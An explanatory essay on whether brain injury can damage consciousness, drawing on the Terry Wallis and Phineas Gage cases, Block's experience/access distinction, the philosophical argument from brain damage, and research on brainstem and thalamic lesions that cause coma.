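# Can consciousness be damaged when the brain is damaged? What brain injury shows about mind and brain

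## What it would mean for consciousness to be damaged

Brain injury can alter almost any part of a person's mental life. A stroke may take away speech or half the visual field, a blow to the head may leave a gap in memory, and damage deep inside the brain may cause a coma. Neurologists and philosophers disagree about what these effects show about consciousness. Many accept the dependence thesis, the claim that human consciousness cannot exist without a working brain. Others reply that injury changes only what a person is conscious of, or takes away the person's ability to show that they are conscious.

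Terry Wallis stopped responding to anyone after a car accident in 1984, and the people caring for him thought he was permanently unconscious. In 2003 he said "Mom", and then "Pepsi", his favourite drink. Joseph Fins, a medical ethicist whose research group examined Wallis after he began to speak, tells the story in *The Complicated Legacy of Terry Wallis and His Brain Injury*, published in Issues in Science and Technology. Fins and his colleagues suspected that Wallis had spent at least some of those nineteen years in a minimally conscious state, in which a patient gives slight, inconsistent but definite signs of awareness. Doctors had agreed on a definition of that state only in 2002. His family had noticed glimmers of awareness over the years and had asked for a neurologist, but were told it would cost too much and make no difference. One night in 1993, his elderly roommate suffocated,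 tangled in the bedsheets. Wallis's mother remembered finding her son with his eyes wide open, and he would not sleep. Once he could talk again, she became convinced that he had been aware of something that night.

Brain scans do not settle whether she was right. Voss, Giacino and Schiff (2006), in *Possible axonal regrowth in late recovery from the minimally conscious state*, used a method that tracks how water diffuses along nerve fibres to compare Wallis with 20 healthy people. They found widespread damage that did not change between two scans 18 months apart, and large regions towards the back of the brain where the fibres looked unusually well aligned. By the second scan that pattern had faded, a similar one had appeared in the cerebellum, which coordinates movement, and Wallis's movements had improved markedly. They proposed that nerve fibres had regrown. That may explain how he got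 better, but he was already talking when the scanning began, so the scans cannot show when his awareness returned, or whether he had ever lost it.

The facts fit several accounts of what Wallis experienced. He may have experienced nothing until shortly before he spoke, drifted in and out of experience for years without being able to say so, or had experiences that he promptly forgot. For much of that time, a visitor at his bedside would have seen the same thing in each case.

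### What an injury might do

Two terms help distinguish these histories. The contents of consciousness are what a person experiences at a given moment, such as a colour, a pain or a thought. A global state is the person's overall condition, such as wakefulness, dreaming, anaesthesia or coma.

An injury can remove one kind of conscious content without changing the global state of consciousness. For example, damage to the part of the brain that handles early vision can leave a blind patch in the visual field while the person still hears, feels pain and thinks as before. Hardly anyone disputes that this happens, but people disagree about what it proves. A critic can accept every such case and still hold that consciousness itself is undamaged and only has less content.

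An injury can also leave experience intact but prevent the person from reporting it. If the damage is to the muscles or the nerves that drive them, the person can still think about what is happening but cannot speak or move. The patient in *Memory During the Presumed Vegetative State* (2020) seems to have been in a similar position. He met the clinical criteria for the vegetative state, which many doctors now call unresponsive wakefulness syndrome. Patients in this state are awake but show no behavioural sign of awareness. After he recovered, he reported rich memories of that time. If the injury blocks an earlier stage, information about what the person sees or feels may never reach the systems that reason and decide, and then the person could not report it even if they were able to speak.

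That patient could tell his story only because his memory had kept working. If an injury or a drug stops someone from forming new memories, they may be in pain at noon and sincerely deny it at one o'clock. The denial is good evidence that they don't remember any pain, but poor evidence that they felt none. If the patient had regained his speech without his memories, his doctors would have had no reason to revise the diagnosis.

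More drastically, the injury might abolish the global state in which experience occurs. Arousal, or wakefulness, is an unreliable sign of whether this has happened. A patient can have open eyes and cycles of sleeping and waking without being aware. When the neurosurgeon Bryan Jennett and the neurologist Fred Plum first described the vegetative state in 1972, they wrote that there "seems" to be wakefulness without awareness. Fins, who knew both men, reads the verb as a deliberate hedge, since they could not look inside a living patient's brain for signs of awareness. People who are dreaming have experiences without being awake, so a person who cannot be roused may still be having them too.

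Finally, an injury might divide one consciousness into two, each with experiences that the other lacks. It would be odd to call this a loss, because there might be as much experience as before, or more, though it would no longer be unified.

### Experience and access

Much of this question depends on a distinction made by the philosopher Ned Block. In *On a confusion about a function of consciousness*, Block (1995) argued that the word "consciousness" covers at least two different things, and that scientists who confuse them draw bad conclusions. Phenomenal consciousness is experience: what it is like to taste coffee, or to have a toothache. Block admits that he cannot define it without circularity and can only point to examples. Access consciousness is about the use of information. A state is access-conscious when its content is ready for use as a premise in reasoning and for the rational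 control of action and speech. Block gives speech the least weight of the three, because he wants to allow that chimpanzees have access consciousness too.

In Block's best-known example, you are deep in conversation when, at noon, you suddenly realise that a pneumatic drill has been hammering outside the window for some time. On his account, you experienced the noise all along but gained access to it only at noon. Critics who distrust introspection dislike the example, and a sceptic can say that your ears registered the sound before noon but you did not experience it until you attended to it. Block claims only that the example shows that experience and access are different concepts, and that it puts the burden of proof on anyone who thinks they always occur together.

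Block imagines an animal that has experiences and then suffers an injury that destroys its centres of reasoning and rational control. It has lost access, but whether it has also lost experience depends on whether the two rest on the same machinery, and nobody can settle that by definition. Some philosophers and psychologists hold that experience is a kind of access, so an injury that ends all access also ends all experience. Block disagrees, though he concedes that access is the natural candidate for anyone who wants to reduce experience to something scientists can measure. If he is right, a patient with no access at all might still be in pain.

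Block criticizes an inference drawn from blindsight, in which people respond at better than chance to things in a part of the visual field where they say they see nothing. These people cannot use what they detect there for reasoning or spontaneous action, and many writers concluded that experience must be what makes information usable. But the patients seem to lack both experience and access, so the missing access alone may explain the failure. Inferring lost experience from lost report is a similar mistake, and Block says he does not assume that "if you don't say it you haven't got it".

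### Four views of mind and brain

Philosophers disagree about how experience relates to the brain. The 2025 revision of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dualism* (2003) cites a 2020 survey of professional philosophers in which 51 per cent accepted or leaned towards physicalism about consciousness, 22 per cent towards some form of dualism and 8 per cent towards panpsychism, the view that the things physics describes are wholly or partly mental. The question did not offer idealism as an answer.

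Physicalism, formerly called materialism, is the view that mental states are physical states or nothing over and above them. On the simplest version, pain is a state of the nervous system just as water is H2O. The main argument for physicalism is that physical causes seem to be enough to explain everything a body does, so if pain is what makes you pull your hand from a hot stove, pain must be one of those causes. Physicalists accept that the mental supervenes on the physical, meaning that everything physical about a person determines everything mental about them. Their hardest problem is that no one can yet explain why any particular brain activity should feel like something. In 1866 the biologist T. H. Huxley found this as unaccountable as the appearance of the djinn when Aladdin rubs his lamp.

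Property dualism is the view that brains have mental properties that are not physical properties, though there is no soul. Property dualists think that experience is something extra, which is a stronger claim than that psychology needs its own vocabulary. Meteorologists need the word "hurricane", which physics cannot translate neatly, yet a hurricane is nothing but air and water in motion. Property dualists commonly add that laws of nature tie experience to the brain, so that in our world the same brain state always brings the same experience, even though the two are not identical. The causal argument is a problem for them too, because if physical causes are enough to explain what we do, experience seems to have no effect. Frank Jackson, who wrote one of the classic defences in 1982, later gave up the view for physicalism.

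Substance dualism holds that the mind is a non-physical thing distinct from the body. Plato and Descartes held this view and thought that the mind could exist without the body. Most substance dualists believe that mind and body act on each other, so they expect brain damage to make a difference. Elizabeth of Bohemia asked Descartes how such different things could interact, and later critics objected that interaction would break the conservation of energy. Defenders answer that the law covers only isolated systems, and that a body acted on by a mind is not isolated. Some add the instrument theory, on which brain damage blocks the mind's input and output but leaves the mind itself intact. The dependence thesis does not necessarily refute substance dualism. Martine Nida-Rümelin, for example, defends an immaterial subject without claiming that it can exist on its own.

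Idealism is the view that reality, including the brain, is fundamentally mental. George Berkeley defended a version in the eighteenth century, and some schools within the Indian tradition of Vedanta are idealist. Idealists accept that people have brains and that strokes can blind them. They hold that the stroke and the blindness are both mental, and that the regular connection between them holds within a mental world. Idealism is therefore compatible with the findings of neurology, but idealists must explain why a mental world behaves so consistently like a physical one.

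### What a lesion can show

The evidence mainly concerns four structures. The brainstem joins the brain to the spinal cord. It regulates breathing and heartbeat, and groups of cells in its upper part keep the rest of the brain awake. The thalamus, a pair of egg-shaped bodies near the centre of the brain, relays most sensory signals to the cortex and constantly exchanges signals with it. The cortex is the brain's folded outer layer, a few millimetres thick. An area at the back handles early vision, and others handle touch, language or planning. The corpus callosum is a thick band of nerve fibres that connects the left and right halves of the cortex.

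A lesion is a damaged or destroyed region of the brain. According to Scientific American's *The Footprints of Consciousness*, careful study of patients with limited damage has taught us more about the brain and the conscious mind than any other kind of clinical or laboratory work. Lesions are so informative because they interfere with how the brain works. If a scanner shows that a region becomes active whenever someone does a task, the activity could still be a by-product. But if a person loses the ability when the region is destroyed, the region was contributing something to it.

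Losing consciousness when a part of the body fails does not show what that part contributed to consciousness. When the heart stops, a person loses consciousness within seconds, but nobody concludes that the heart produces experience. The heart is an enabling condition, meaning that it must work for experience to occur but does not itself produce or constitute experience. The same may be true of parts of the brain. If damage to a small area of the brainstem ends all sign of consciousness, the loss alone does not show whether experience arises in that area or whether the area only supplies what the rest of the brain needs to stay awake.

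Evidence that a brain region is sufficient for experience, meaning that it could sustain experience alone, comes from what survives damage, not from what is lost. If a patient loses a large piece of brain and still has experiences, the remaining tissue must be enough, at least together with the rest of the body, and the missing piece cannot be necessary for experience in general.

Even claims that a region is necessary need some care. Damage in one place can disturb healthy circuits far away, so the damaged region may not be the one that normally performs the lost function. *Interpreting and validating complexity and causality in lesion-symptom prognoses* raises the question of whether a lost region was ever necessary if the symptom lasts only until surviving circuits adapt. Different systems in the brain can also do the same job, which researchers call degeneracy. Damage to only one of them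 may then produce no symptom, even though the brain needs at least one. *How to Characterize the Function of a Brain Region* describes how degeneracy undermined brain mappers' early hope that lesions would reveal the necessary regions and scans the sufficient ones.

Researchers can learn more by comparing patients. In a single dissociation, a lesion impairs one ability and spares another. Damage to Broca's area, in the frontal part of the cortex, typically impairs the production of speech much more than the understanding of it. Taken alone, that might mean only that speaking is harder than understanding, and so more easily impaired by any injury. Damage to Wernicke's area, further back, has the opposite effect, impairing comprehension while speech remains fluent. Together, the two patterns form a double dissociation, which a difference in difficulty cannot explain. The usual conclusion is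 that the two abilities depend on partly separate systems. Critics reply that this presupposes a mind built from fairly independent modules, an assumption that *Neuropsychological assessment methodology revisited* treats as open to serious dispute.

An examiner can test speaking and understanding separately, but learns about experience mostly through what patients say and do, which depends on access. A double dissociation between experience and access would require two patients. One would have access without experience, and could at least describe the condition: "I know there is a line there, but I don't see it." Block knew of no clear case of this. The other would have experience without access, and could not describe it, point to it or act on it deliberately, so at the bedside that patient would look just like someone who experienced nothing.

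## The argument from brain damage

Long before anyone knew what the brain does, people inferred from the body's vulnerability that the mind is mortal. In the first century BC, the Roman poet Lucretius wrote *De Rerum Natura* (*On the Nature of Things*) to free his readers from the fear of death, arguing that the mind dies with the body. He drew on everyday observations. Children are weak in both body and mind, judgement matures as the body grows strong, and in old age "thought hobbles, tongue wanders, and the mind gives way". Sick people rave, or sink into a stupor in which they cannot hear or recognise their weeping family. Strong wine makes a man stagger, stutter and pick fights. A man having a seizure drops as if struck by lightning, foams and groans, and takes some time to recover his senses.

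None of this yet shows that the mind can die, so Lucretius adds two arguments. The first is that if wine can confuse the mind, something harsher could destroy it. The second is that curing a mind means adding, rearranging or removing parts of it, and nothing immortal can be changed in these ways. The step from confusion to destruction is weaker than it looks. Shuffling a pack of cards destroys their order, but no amount of shuffling destroys a card. Lucretius is right if the mind is like the order, but his opponents think it is like the cards.

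Lucretius placed the mind "in the middle region of the breast", where people feel fear and joy, rather than in the brain (*Munro's Lucretius Book III*). This mistake does little harm to his argument, which depends on mind and body failing together, wherever in the body the mind may be.

The philosopher David Hume drew a general rule from these observations in his eighteenth-century essay *Of the Immortality of the Soul*. If every change we have seen in one thing comes with a proportionate change in another, then, by analogy, when one dissolves completely, so does the other. Hume thought that mind and body fit the rule, since both are weak in infancy, vigorous in adulthood, disordered in sickness and feeble in old age. "Their common dissolution in death" therefore seemed unavoidable to him.

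By the time the philosopher Paul Churchland wrote his textbook *Matter and Consciousness* (1984), the argument concerned the brain rather than the body as a whole. Churchland argued that all known mental phenomena depend on the brain, and that this "neural dependence" comes close to refuting substance dualism outright. *The Argument from Brain Damage Vindicated* (Gennaro and Fishman, 2015) identifies the kinds of damage that impair perception, memory, language, emotion, decision-making and moral judgement. People with damage to the insula, a fold of cortex hidden under the side of the brain, may lose the ability to feel disgust. People with damage to the amygdala, an almond-shaped structure beneath the cortex, often fail to react to things that frighten other people. Some patients can understand every word a friend says but not recognise the friend's voice. Gennaro and Fishman conclude that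 consciousness needs a working brain, and that there is therefore no life after death.

### Four premises and three conclusions

The argument combines several claims that people can accept or reject separately:

1. Damage to particular parts of the brain changes or removes particular mental capacities.
2. At least some of this damage changes what the person experiences, and not merely what the person can take in, say or do.
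3. If damage to parts of the brain removes parts of the mind, then destroying the whole brain removes the whole mind.
4. If experience depends on the brain this closely, the best explanation is that experience is brain activity.

Premises 1 and 2 are enough to show that the brain affects experience. Defenders of the instrument theory deny premise 2, but most people can check it against their own experience of being drunk. Alcohol muddles their thinking as well as slowing their speech.

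Many dualists have always accepted this conclusion. Feser (2009), in *Churchland on dualism, Part III*, defends Thomas Aquinas's view that only the intellect is immaterial. On this view, seeing, feeling and imagining are bodily, and the intellect cannot work without the images that imagination supplies, so brain damage should disturb even abstract thought. On Feser's reading, Descartes attributed sensations and emotions to the union of soul and body, not to the soul alone, so he too would have expected a head injury to change them.

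Premise 3 moves the argument from influence to necessity, and so to the dependence thesis. Gennaro and Fishman favour physicalism but stress that the thesis does not require it. A property dualist can accept the thesis, and so can a substance dualist who thinks the soul never works without the brain.

The strongest conclusion, that experience is brain activity, also needs premise 4. J. J. C. Smart, an early identity theorist, argued in 1959 that each type of mental state goes with a type of brain state, and that the simplest explanation is that the two are identical. Lycan (2009), in *Giving Dualism its Due*, rejects this argument, although he has been a materialist for forty years. He says that simplicity can favour the identity theory only if both sides agree that nothing distinguishes a pain from the firing of nerve cells, and dualists think that many things do. Lycan also doubts that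 the correlations exist. He argues that neuroscientists will not find "Frenchman" neurons common to everyone who believes that a Frenchman has been assassinated in Trafalgar Square. This example is less persuasive about pains and colours, which may match brain states more closely than beliefs do.

Moreland (2023), in *On the alleged explanatory impotence/conceptual vacuity of substance dualism*, objects to the same step with an analogy. Smith needs a magnet to pick up some iron filings that are out of his reach. A thorough study of the magnet would reveal a good deal about how he does it but very little about what kind of thing Smith is. In the same way, Moreland argues, people's need for a brain in order to think does not show that the brain does the thinking. This is a fair objection to premise 4, but it does not affect premise 3, since a person who could do nothing without a magnet would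 be unable to act when the magnet broke.

Evidence from brain damage does little to decide between physicalism and property dualism, because a property dualist who believes that laws of nature tie experience to the brain expects the same result from every stroke as a physicalist does. It bears mainly on the dependence thesis, and so on premise 3.

### From the parts to the whole

Gennaro and Fishman quote the historian Richard Carrier, who argues that if destroying parts of a brain destroys parts of a mind, destroying all of the brain will destroy all of the mind. This projects from cases that people have observed to one that they have not, and such projections can fail. If you cool a gas at constant pressure, its volume shrinks in proportion to its absolute temperature, so a line extended through the measurements reaches zero volume at absolute zero. But real gases turn into liquids first,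 and the liquid still takes up space.

Some brain injuries remove particular mental abilities. The inference that destroying the whole brain would end the whole mind holds if every part of the mind depends on some part of the brain. It fails if some part of the mind, perhaps the part that has experiences, does not. Injuries that each remove one ability cannot rule out such a part, however many of them there are, because the injured person still has experiences.

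Progressive dementia is a better test than a stroke, because the damage spreads through one person's brain over years. Alzheimer's disease usually begins in and around the hippocampus, a structure deep in the temporal lobe that people need to form new memories. At first patients forget what happened that morning but remember their schooldays well. Gennaro and Fishman cite research suggesting that this leaves some of them with a "petrified self", an outdated picture of who they are, which may be why they don't realise that anything is wrong. Later they lose words, get lost in familiar streets and fail to recognise their children. In the last stage many can no longer speak or walk.

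Memory, language and reasoning decline much as Hume described. They shrink as the brain damage spreads, and by the end so little remains that we need to extrapolate only slightly to conclude that none survives death. It would be strange to think that a woman who has not understood a sentence for two years will understand language again once the rest of her brain has stopped working.

Experience does not seem to shrink in the same way. The same woman may wince when a nurse moves her stiff arm and relax when someone strokes her hand, and nothing about her behaviour suggests that she only half feels the pain. As far as anyone can tell from outside, dementia takes away most of what she can be conscious of but leaves her conscious until shortly before she dies. If she does lose experience itself, she loses it fairly abruptly at the end, so there is no long decline to extrapolate from.

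A defender of the dependence thesis can fill this gap in two ways. The first is to hold that experience is nothing more than a set of abilities to notice, remember, reason and react, so losing them all means losing experience. That relies on a theory of consciousness that Block and others reject, and that the evidence from dementia cannot establish. The second is to find kinds of brain disruption that end experience while the person is still alive.

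Dementia raises an awkward question for anyone who expects to survive death as the same person. Gennaro and Fishman ask whether someone who dies with severe amnesia will still have it in the afterlife. If so, survival is not worth much. If not, something must restore the lost memories, and believers need to explain what does this and where the memories were in the meantime.

### Phineas Gage

Character seems closer than memory to what a person is, so writers on mind and brain often return to the case of Phineas Gage, a railway foreman in Vermont. On 13 September 1848, when he was 25, a blasting charge he was preparing went off early and drove an iron rod through his skull. The rod permanently damaged his left eye and destroyed part of his frontal lobe, the front portion of the cortex. He survived, but in the usual version of the story, a reliable and well-liked man became stubborn, impulsive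 and rude, and his friends said that he was "no longer Gage". Gennaro and Fishman, citing a neuropsychology textbook, present this version as a classic example of brain damage changing a personality.

Other writers have told Gage's story more colourfully. Malcolm Macmillan, a psychologist and historian who has spent decades checking accounts of the case, combined modern versions into a composite in which Gage is a drunken, quarrelsome bully who will not work, exhibits himself at fairgrounds and dies penniless. According to Macmillan's *Phineas Gage* (2008), much of what people have written about Gage is completely wrong. Slate's *From a virtuous foreman to a sociopathic drifter* (2014) notes that the errors began the day after the accident, when a local newspaper misstated the rod's diameter.

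Schleim (2022), in *Neuroscience Education Begins With Good Science*, reviews the few sources on Gage from the period. The main source for his change of character is John Harlow, the local physician who treated him. Harlow published his detailed account in 1868, some twenty years after the accident and eight years after Gage's death, and it is vague on many points. Henry Bigelow, a Harvard surgeon who spent about two months with Gage roughly a year after the accident, declared him completely restored in body and mind. Neither was a neutral observer, since Harlow was drawn to phrenology, which assigned each character trait its own place in the brain, and Bigelow was known for opposing the idea that mental functions have separate locations.

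Gage's later life does not fit the legend. He worked with horses on a farm, then moved to Chile and drove a stagecoach, a job that required him to keep a strict timetable, deal with passengers and look after animals. A doctor who knew him in South America found "no impairment whatever of his mental faculties". That doctor and Bigelow had not known Gage before the accident, so they could have missed a subtle change, but they could hardly have missed habitual lying or violence. In *More About Phineas Gage, especially after the accident*, Macmillan suggests that the changes Harlow described may have lasted only three or four years, and that the routine of driving a coach may have helped Gage relearn what he had lost.

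Damage to the frontal lobe is also not the only possible cause of the changes. Gage had suffered a severe infection, fever and coma, and he may have been traumatised. His old employers refused to take him back, which might also explain his swearing. Schleim examined 25 journal articles on the case published between 1994 and 2020. Of these, 23 described a change of personality and 13 attributed psychopathic features to him, such as lying or violence. Only 4 reported his recovery, and only 1 considered an explanation other than the brain injury.

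Schleim still thinks it likely that Gage behaved differently after the accident, which is about as much as the records support. Losing Gage's case as strong evidence hardly weakens premise 1, because researchers have since tested groups of patients with damage to the ventromedial prefrontal cortex, the lower middle part of the frontal lobes. Gennaro and Fishman report that these patients are more likely than other people to judge attempted murder morally acceptable and pay little attention to the future consequences of their choices.

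His recovery matters more for premise 3. The destroyed tissue did not grow back, so if Gage did regain his manners, he did so with the brain tissue he had left. That would mean decent behaviour cannot be permanently tied to one piece of brain. This is compatible with the dependence thesis, since the rest of his brain may have taken over the work, and Gennaro and Fishman point out that their argument does not need each mental function to have its own location. But it would mean that nobody can establish the thesis just by matching each part of the mind to a part of the brain.

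Gage's case also offers little evidence about experience itself, since a bad-tempered man is as conscious as a placid one. Gage reportedly stayed conscious and responsive while his workmates took him home with a hole through the front of his head. If so, losing part of his frontal lobe did not by itself end his consciousness. He fell into a coma soon afterwards, but by then he also had the infection and fever.

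### What is left for the soul to do

Churchland argues that if reasoning, emotion and consciousness took place in something distinct from the brain, and that thing depended on the brain only to supply sensory experience and carry out acts of will, then they should be fairly safe from brain damage. In fact, Churchland says, the exact opposite is true.

Lycan accepts the facts but asks why any dualist should suppose that the mind needs the brain only for input and output, and what dualist "ever said, or even implied," such a thing. Descartes knew that the mind depends on the brain in detail. Lycan thinks a dualist can even explain why. The pattern of light on the retina carries far less information than the visual experience that follows, so something has to do an enormous amount of conversion in between, and the brain could do it. A mind may also need a brain to think, much as most people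 need a calculator for complicated reasoning. Lycan finds this picture implausible, but only because he already finds dualism implausible.

Lycan is right about the logic. Churchland's prediction depends on two suppositions, that the mind is separate from the brain and that it needs the brain only for certain things. If the prediction fails, a dualist can keep the separate mind and give up the limit on what it needs the brain for. Churchland's argument still works against anyone who accepts that limit, and defenders of the instrument theory come close to accepting it.

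The calculator comparison has a weakness, though. A man who loses his calculator can still see, remember his wife's name, feel annoyed and do easy sums. We know that he is separate from the calculator partly because he can do so much without it. Gennaro and Fishman argue that a soul without a brain could not see, hear, recognise, understand, learn, remember, think or decide, and would have no emotions, desires or character. "So what's left for a soul to do?" they ask. They admit that the evidence cannot strictly rule out a soul that survives death, but think that such a soul would be "effectively indistinguishable from 'nothing'".

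Lycan's dualist can reply that a mind unable to do anything alone may still contribute something. Two people can carry a piano that neither could lift alone, and perhaps mind and brain remember and reason together in the same way. This is consistent with everything on Gennaro and Fishman's list. But we can see both people carrying the piano, and brain damage gives no sign of a second contributor. Dualists such as Feser and Moreland agree that the reasons for believing in a soul lie elsewhere, in what we know of ourselves from the inside and in philosophical arguments that no scan could confirm or refute. On those terms the soul may survive the argument from brain damage, but the reply doesn't support the hope that it will go on remembering and thinking after the brain has gone.

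The list also has a weak point. Gennaro and Fishman compiled it from many patients, each of whom had lost a few abilities and kept the rest, and nearly all of whom were plainly still conscious. A dualist could say that the soul's only remaining role is to have the experiences, whatever they are. Gennaro and Fishman themselves call the overall capacity for awareness the most essential aspect of a soul. To show that this capacity also depends on the brain, they cite dreamless sleep, general anaesthesia and coma rather than local damage, and even there they say only that awareness "may be minimal or absent".

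## Damage to the brainstem and thalamus

Coma is the effect of brain injury closest to the loss of consciousness that the argument from brain damage needs. A patient in a coma is alive but cannot be roused and shows no sign of experiencing anything. *Disorders of Consciousness* lists two causes: widespread damage to the cerebral hemispheres, or a lesion in the part of the brainstem that keeps the brain awake. The brainstem lesion can be very small. Grady, Boes and Geerling (2022) review the animal and human research in *A Century Searching for the Neurons Necessary for Wakefulness* and conclude that the upper brainstem is the only place in the nervous system where a single focal lesion can cause coma. By contrast, some patients have stayed conscious after surgeons removed half of their cortex.

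### How the brainstem keeps the cortex awake

In 1949 the physiologists Giuseppe Moruzzi and Horace Magoun electrically stimulated the brainstems of cats while recording the electrical activity of the cortex with electroencephalography (EEG). In deep sleep the EEG shows large, slow waves because many cells are firing in step, while in an alert animal the waves are small and fast. Stimulating any part of a long zone from the bottom of the brainstem up to the thalamus changed the EEG to that of an alert animal.

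The effect might have occurred simply because the cats felt something, since the main pathway for touch also runs through the brainstem. Moruzzi and Magoun tested this by destroying parts of the midbrain, the top section of the brainstem. Damage to its sides and underside made no difference, but damage to its core, the tegmentum, eliminated the effect. They concluded that a second pathway, which they named the ascending reticular activating system, runs up to the thalamus alongside the one for touch and arouses the cortex.

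Grady and colleagues point out that the current used to wake the cats pulsed far faster than most brainstem cells ever fire. Stimulating many other places, including nerves outside the brain, also wakes animals. Waking a cat this way therefore does not show that the stimulated cells normally keep it awake.

Experiments that cut the brainstem gave better evidence. In the 1930s Frédéric Bremer cut through the midbrains of cats, and the cortex fell into sleep-like waves. When he cut lower down, between the brainstem and the spinal cord, the cortex still alternated between the rhythms of sleep and waking. Bremer thought the higher cut worked by depriving the brain of sensation. Later experimenters narrowed the boundary to a few millimetres of the pons, the middle section of the brainstem, near where the nerve that carries feeling from the face enters. A cut just in front of that nerve caused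 coma and a cut just behind it did not, which seemed to support Bremer. Then, in the late 1950s, another group tilted the cut so that it separated the nerve from the brain but spared more of the upper pons. These cats did not fall into a coma until the experimenters made a second cut further forward. Tissue in the upper pons, not feeling from the face, had kept them awake.

Without signals from lower parts of the brain, the cortex produces slow waves like those of sleep. Fibres from the upper brainstem run to the thalamus, the hypothalamus and the basal forebrain, which in turn influence the whole cortex. This probably explains why a small lesion in the upper brainstem can cause unconsciousness when the removal of a much larger piece of cortex does not. After such surgery, the remaining cortex still receives arousing signals. But the sources of these signals for both halves of the cortex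 lie close together in the upper brainstem, so one lesion there can destroy them all.

Nobody yet knows which cells matter most for wakefulness. Researchers have silenced or destroyed, one type at a time, the cells that release noradrenaline, serotonin, histamine and other chemicals associated with wakefulness, and the animals stayed awake nearly as much as before, or at most about a third less. Many types of cell may contribute, so that only the loss of all of them causes coma. Or wakefulness may depend mostly on an unidentified group, which Grady and colleagues think fits better with the sharp change over a few millimetres of pons. Some animals with severed midbrains regained waking rhythms over the following month, as do human patients who survive strokes in this region, so the forebrain can eventually become aroused in another way.

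### Strokes that cause coma

Researchers studying people have to rely on accidental damage, mostly from strokes. Parvizi and Damasio (2003), in *Neuroanatomical correlates of brainstem coma*, examined the scans of 47 patients with brainstem strokes, nine of whom had been in a coma. Seven of those nine had damage on both sides of the tegmentum. Four of the nine had damage only in the pons, so a person can fall into a coma with an undamaged midbrain. Of the 38 patients who had not been in a coma, 29 had damage only outside the tegmentum, and the other nine had very small damage to one side of it.

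The coma patients had more damage to the tegmentum as well as damage in particular places, so this comparison cannot fully separate the effect of size from that of location. In *A human brain network derived from coma-causing brainstem lesions*, Fischer, Boes and colleagues (2016) compared 12 lesions that had caused coma with 24 brainstem lesions that had not. They tested point by point whether damage was more common in the coma group, and found one small area where it was, towards the back and side of the upper pons. Ten of the 12 coma-causing lesions involved this area, according to Neuroscience News' *Insight Into the ‘Seat of Human Consciousness’*. The other two patients fell into a coma without damage there, so the area cannot be the only one that matters.

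Fischer and colleagues then used scans of healthy people to find cortical areas whose activity rises and falls with that of the pontine site. They found one in the insula and one in the anterior cingulate cortex, on the inner surface of the frontal lobes. In patients with disorders of consciousness, the activity of these two areas had become less correlated, and the change was greater than in other brain networks. This change may have contributed to the patients' loss of consciousness or resulted from it.

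Edlow, Olchanyi and colleagues mapped the pathway in *Multimodal MRI reveals brainstem connections that sustain wakefulness in human consciousness* (2024). They scanned the brains of three people who had died without neurological disease, traced the nerve fibres with the method Voss and colleagues had used on Terry Wallis, and stained tissue sections to identify the cells. The fibres linked arousal regions in the brainstem, hypothalamus, thalamus and basal forebrain with one another and with the default mode network, a group of cortical areas that contributes to awareness. In scans of living volunteers (84, according to ScienceAlert), the ventral tegmental area, a cluster of dopamine-releasing cells in the midbrain, appeared as a widely connected hub between the arousal regions and the cortex.

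These were healthy brains, so the map shows which connections exist, not which ones a person needs. Destroying the ventral tegmental area and its surroundings in cats and rats caused lasting insomnia rather than coma. Stimulating the hub might still help to wake an injured brain. NIH's *Researchers Map Neural Connections Key to Wakefulness in the Human Brain* (2024) mentions a clinical trial, already under way, of stimulating it in people in a coma after a head injury. In a separate diffusion study, described in *Multimodal MRI reveals three-tiered pathological co-alterations in prolonged disorders of consciousness*, comatose patients had about 20 per cent fewer connections from the brainstem tegmentum to the thalamus, hypothalamus and basal forebrain, which is evidence that the pathway fails in coma.

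Some cortical injuries also cause loss of consciousness, and they too may act through the brainstem. *Cortical lesions causing loss of consciousness are anticorrelated with the dorsal brainstem* compared the locations of patients' lesions with scans of 1,000 healthy people. Patients tended to be unconscious for longer when their lesions were in areas where activity normally falls as activity in the pontine coma site rises. This held after the researchers allowed for lesion size. Baron and Devor (2023), in *From molecule to oblivion*, add that large cortical lesions rarely cause coma, and that when they do, it is usually because pressure inside the skull has damaged the brainstem.

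### The thalamus

Experiments on animals do not support the view of Moruzzi and Magoun's successors that the thalamus is the relay through which the brainstem wakes the cortex. In one experiment, cats were awake and moving within one to three days after surgeons removed almost the whole thalamus, although their EEG took ten days to look normal. Rats that had lost nearly all of the thalamus slept and stayed awake for normal lengths of time. The brainstem may also reach the cortex through the basal forebrain and hypothalamus.

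Thalamic strokes sometimes put people into a coma, but damage to the thalamus alone does not seem to cause lasting coma. In *Can Pure Thalamic Strokes Lead to Severe Impairment of Arousal?*, Jaakkola, Likitalo and colleagues (2025) identified nine patients in a coma or stupor after a stroke involving the thalamus. Five recovered after doctors treated the blocked vessels, despite lasting thalamic damage. The four who did not recover all had damage that extended into the brainstem. None of the five had damage in those brainstem regions, and neither did any of 500 other stroke patients, 39 of whom had thalamic lesions. An earlier study by Hindman and colleagues had found the same pattern.

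These results concern wakefulness and leave open whether experience needs the thalamus. *Does any aspect of mind survive brain damage* lists three patterns of injury found in patients with unresponsive wakefulness syndrome: damage to the thalamus, to the cortex, and to the white matter that connects brain regions. A rat without a thalamus may be awake only in the sense that these patients are. Grady and colleagues argue that wakefulness does not need the thalamus, but they accept that its connections with the cortex are important for the contents of consciousness.

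Attempts to treat patients by stimulating the thalamus have had mixed results. In 2007, Nicholas Schiff and his colleagues reported in Nature on a man who had been in a minimally conscious state for six years after a head injury. They implanted electrodes in the central thalamus on both sides and, over six months, alternated periods with the current on and off without telling the examiners which was which. The man responded more often, controlled his limbs better and ate more by mouth when the current was on. This is good evidence that stimulation helped him, but he was already showing signs of awareness, so it does not show that stimulation can restore consciousness in someone who has none. Aaron Boes, one of Hindman's co-authors, said in a 2018 University of Iowa statement that people had tried thalamic stimulation for disorders of consciousness "without much success", and suggested the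 hypothalamus or basal forebrain as better targets.

Schiff's group later tried stimulating the central thalamus in people with milder disabilities. In a 2023 trial, they implanted electrodes in six people who were conscious but had lasting problems with attention and mental speed after head injuries. Five completed the trial, and each became between 15 and 52 per cent faster at joining numbers and letters in alternating order. The trial was small and mainly tested feasibility, but it suggests that the central thalamus affects how well a conscious brain works, which is different from determining whether the brain is conscious.

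### Does the brainstem produce experience?

Researchers disagree about what the brainstem normally contributes to consciousness, but those on both sides accept that damage to a small part of it can end consciousness. They infer this from patients' behavior and EEG, and neither is conclusive. Some patients who cannot respond turn out to be aware, and the drug atropine can slow people's EEG while they remain awake and able to converse. Still, neither side thinks that a patient in a deep brainstem coma is having experiences as usual.

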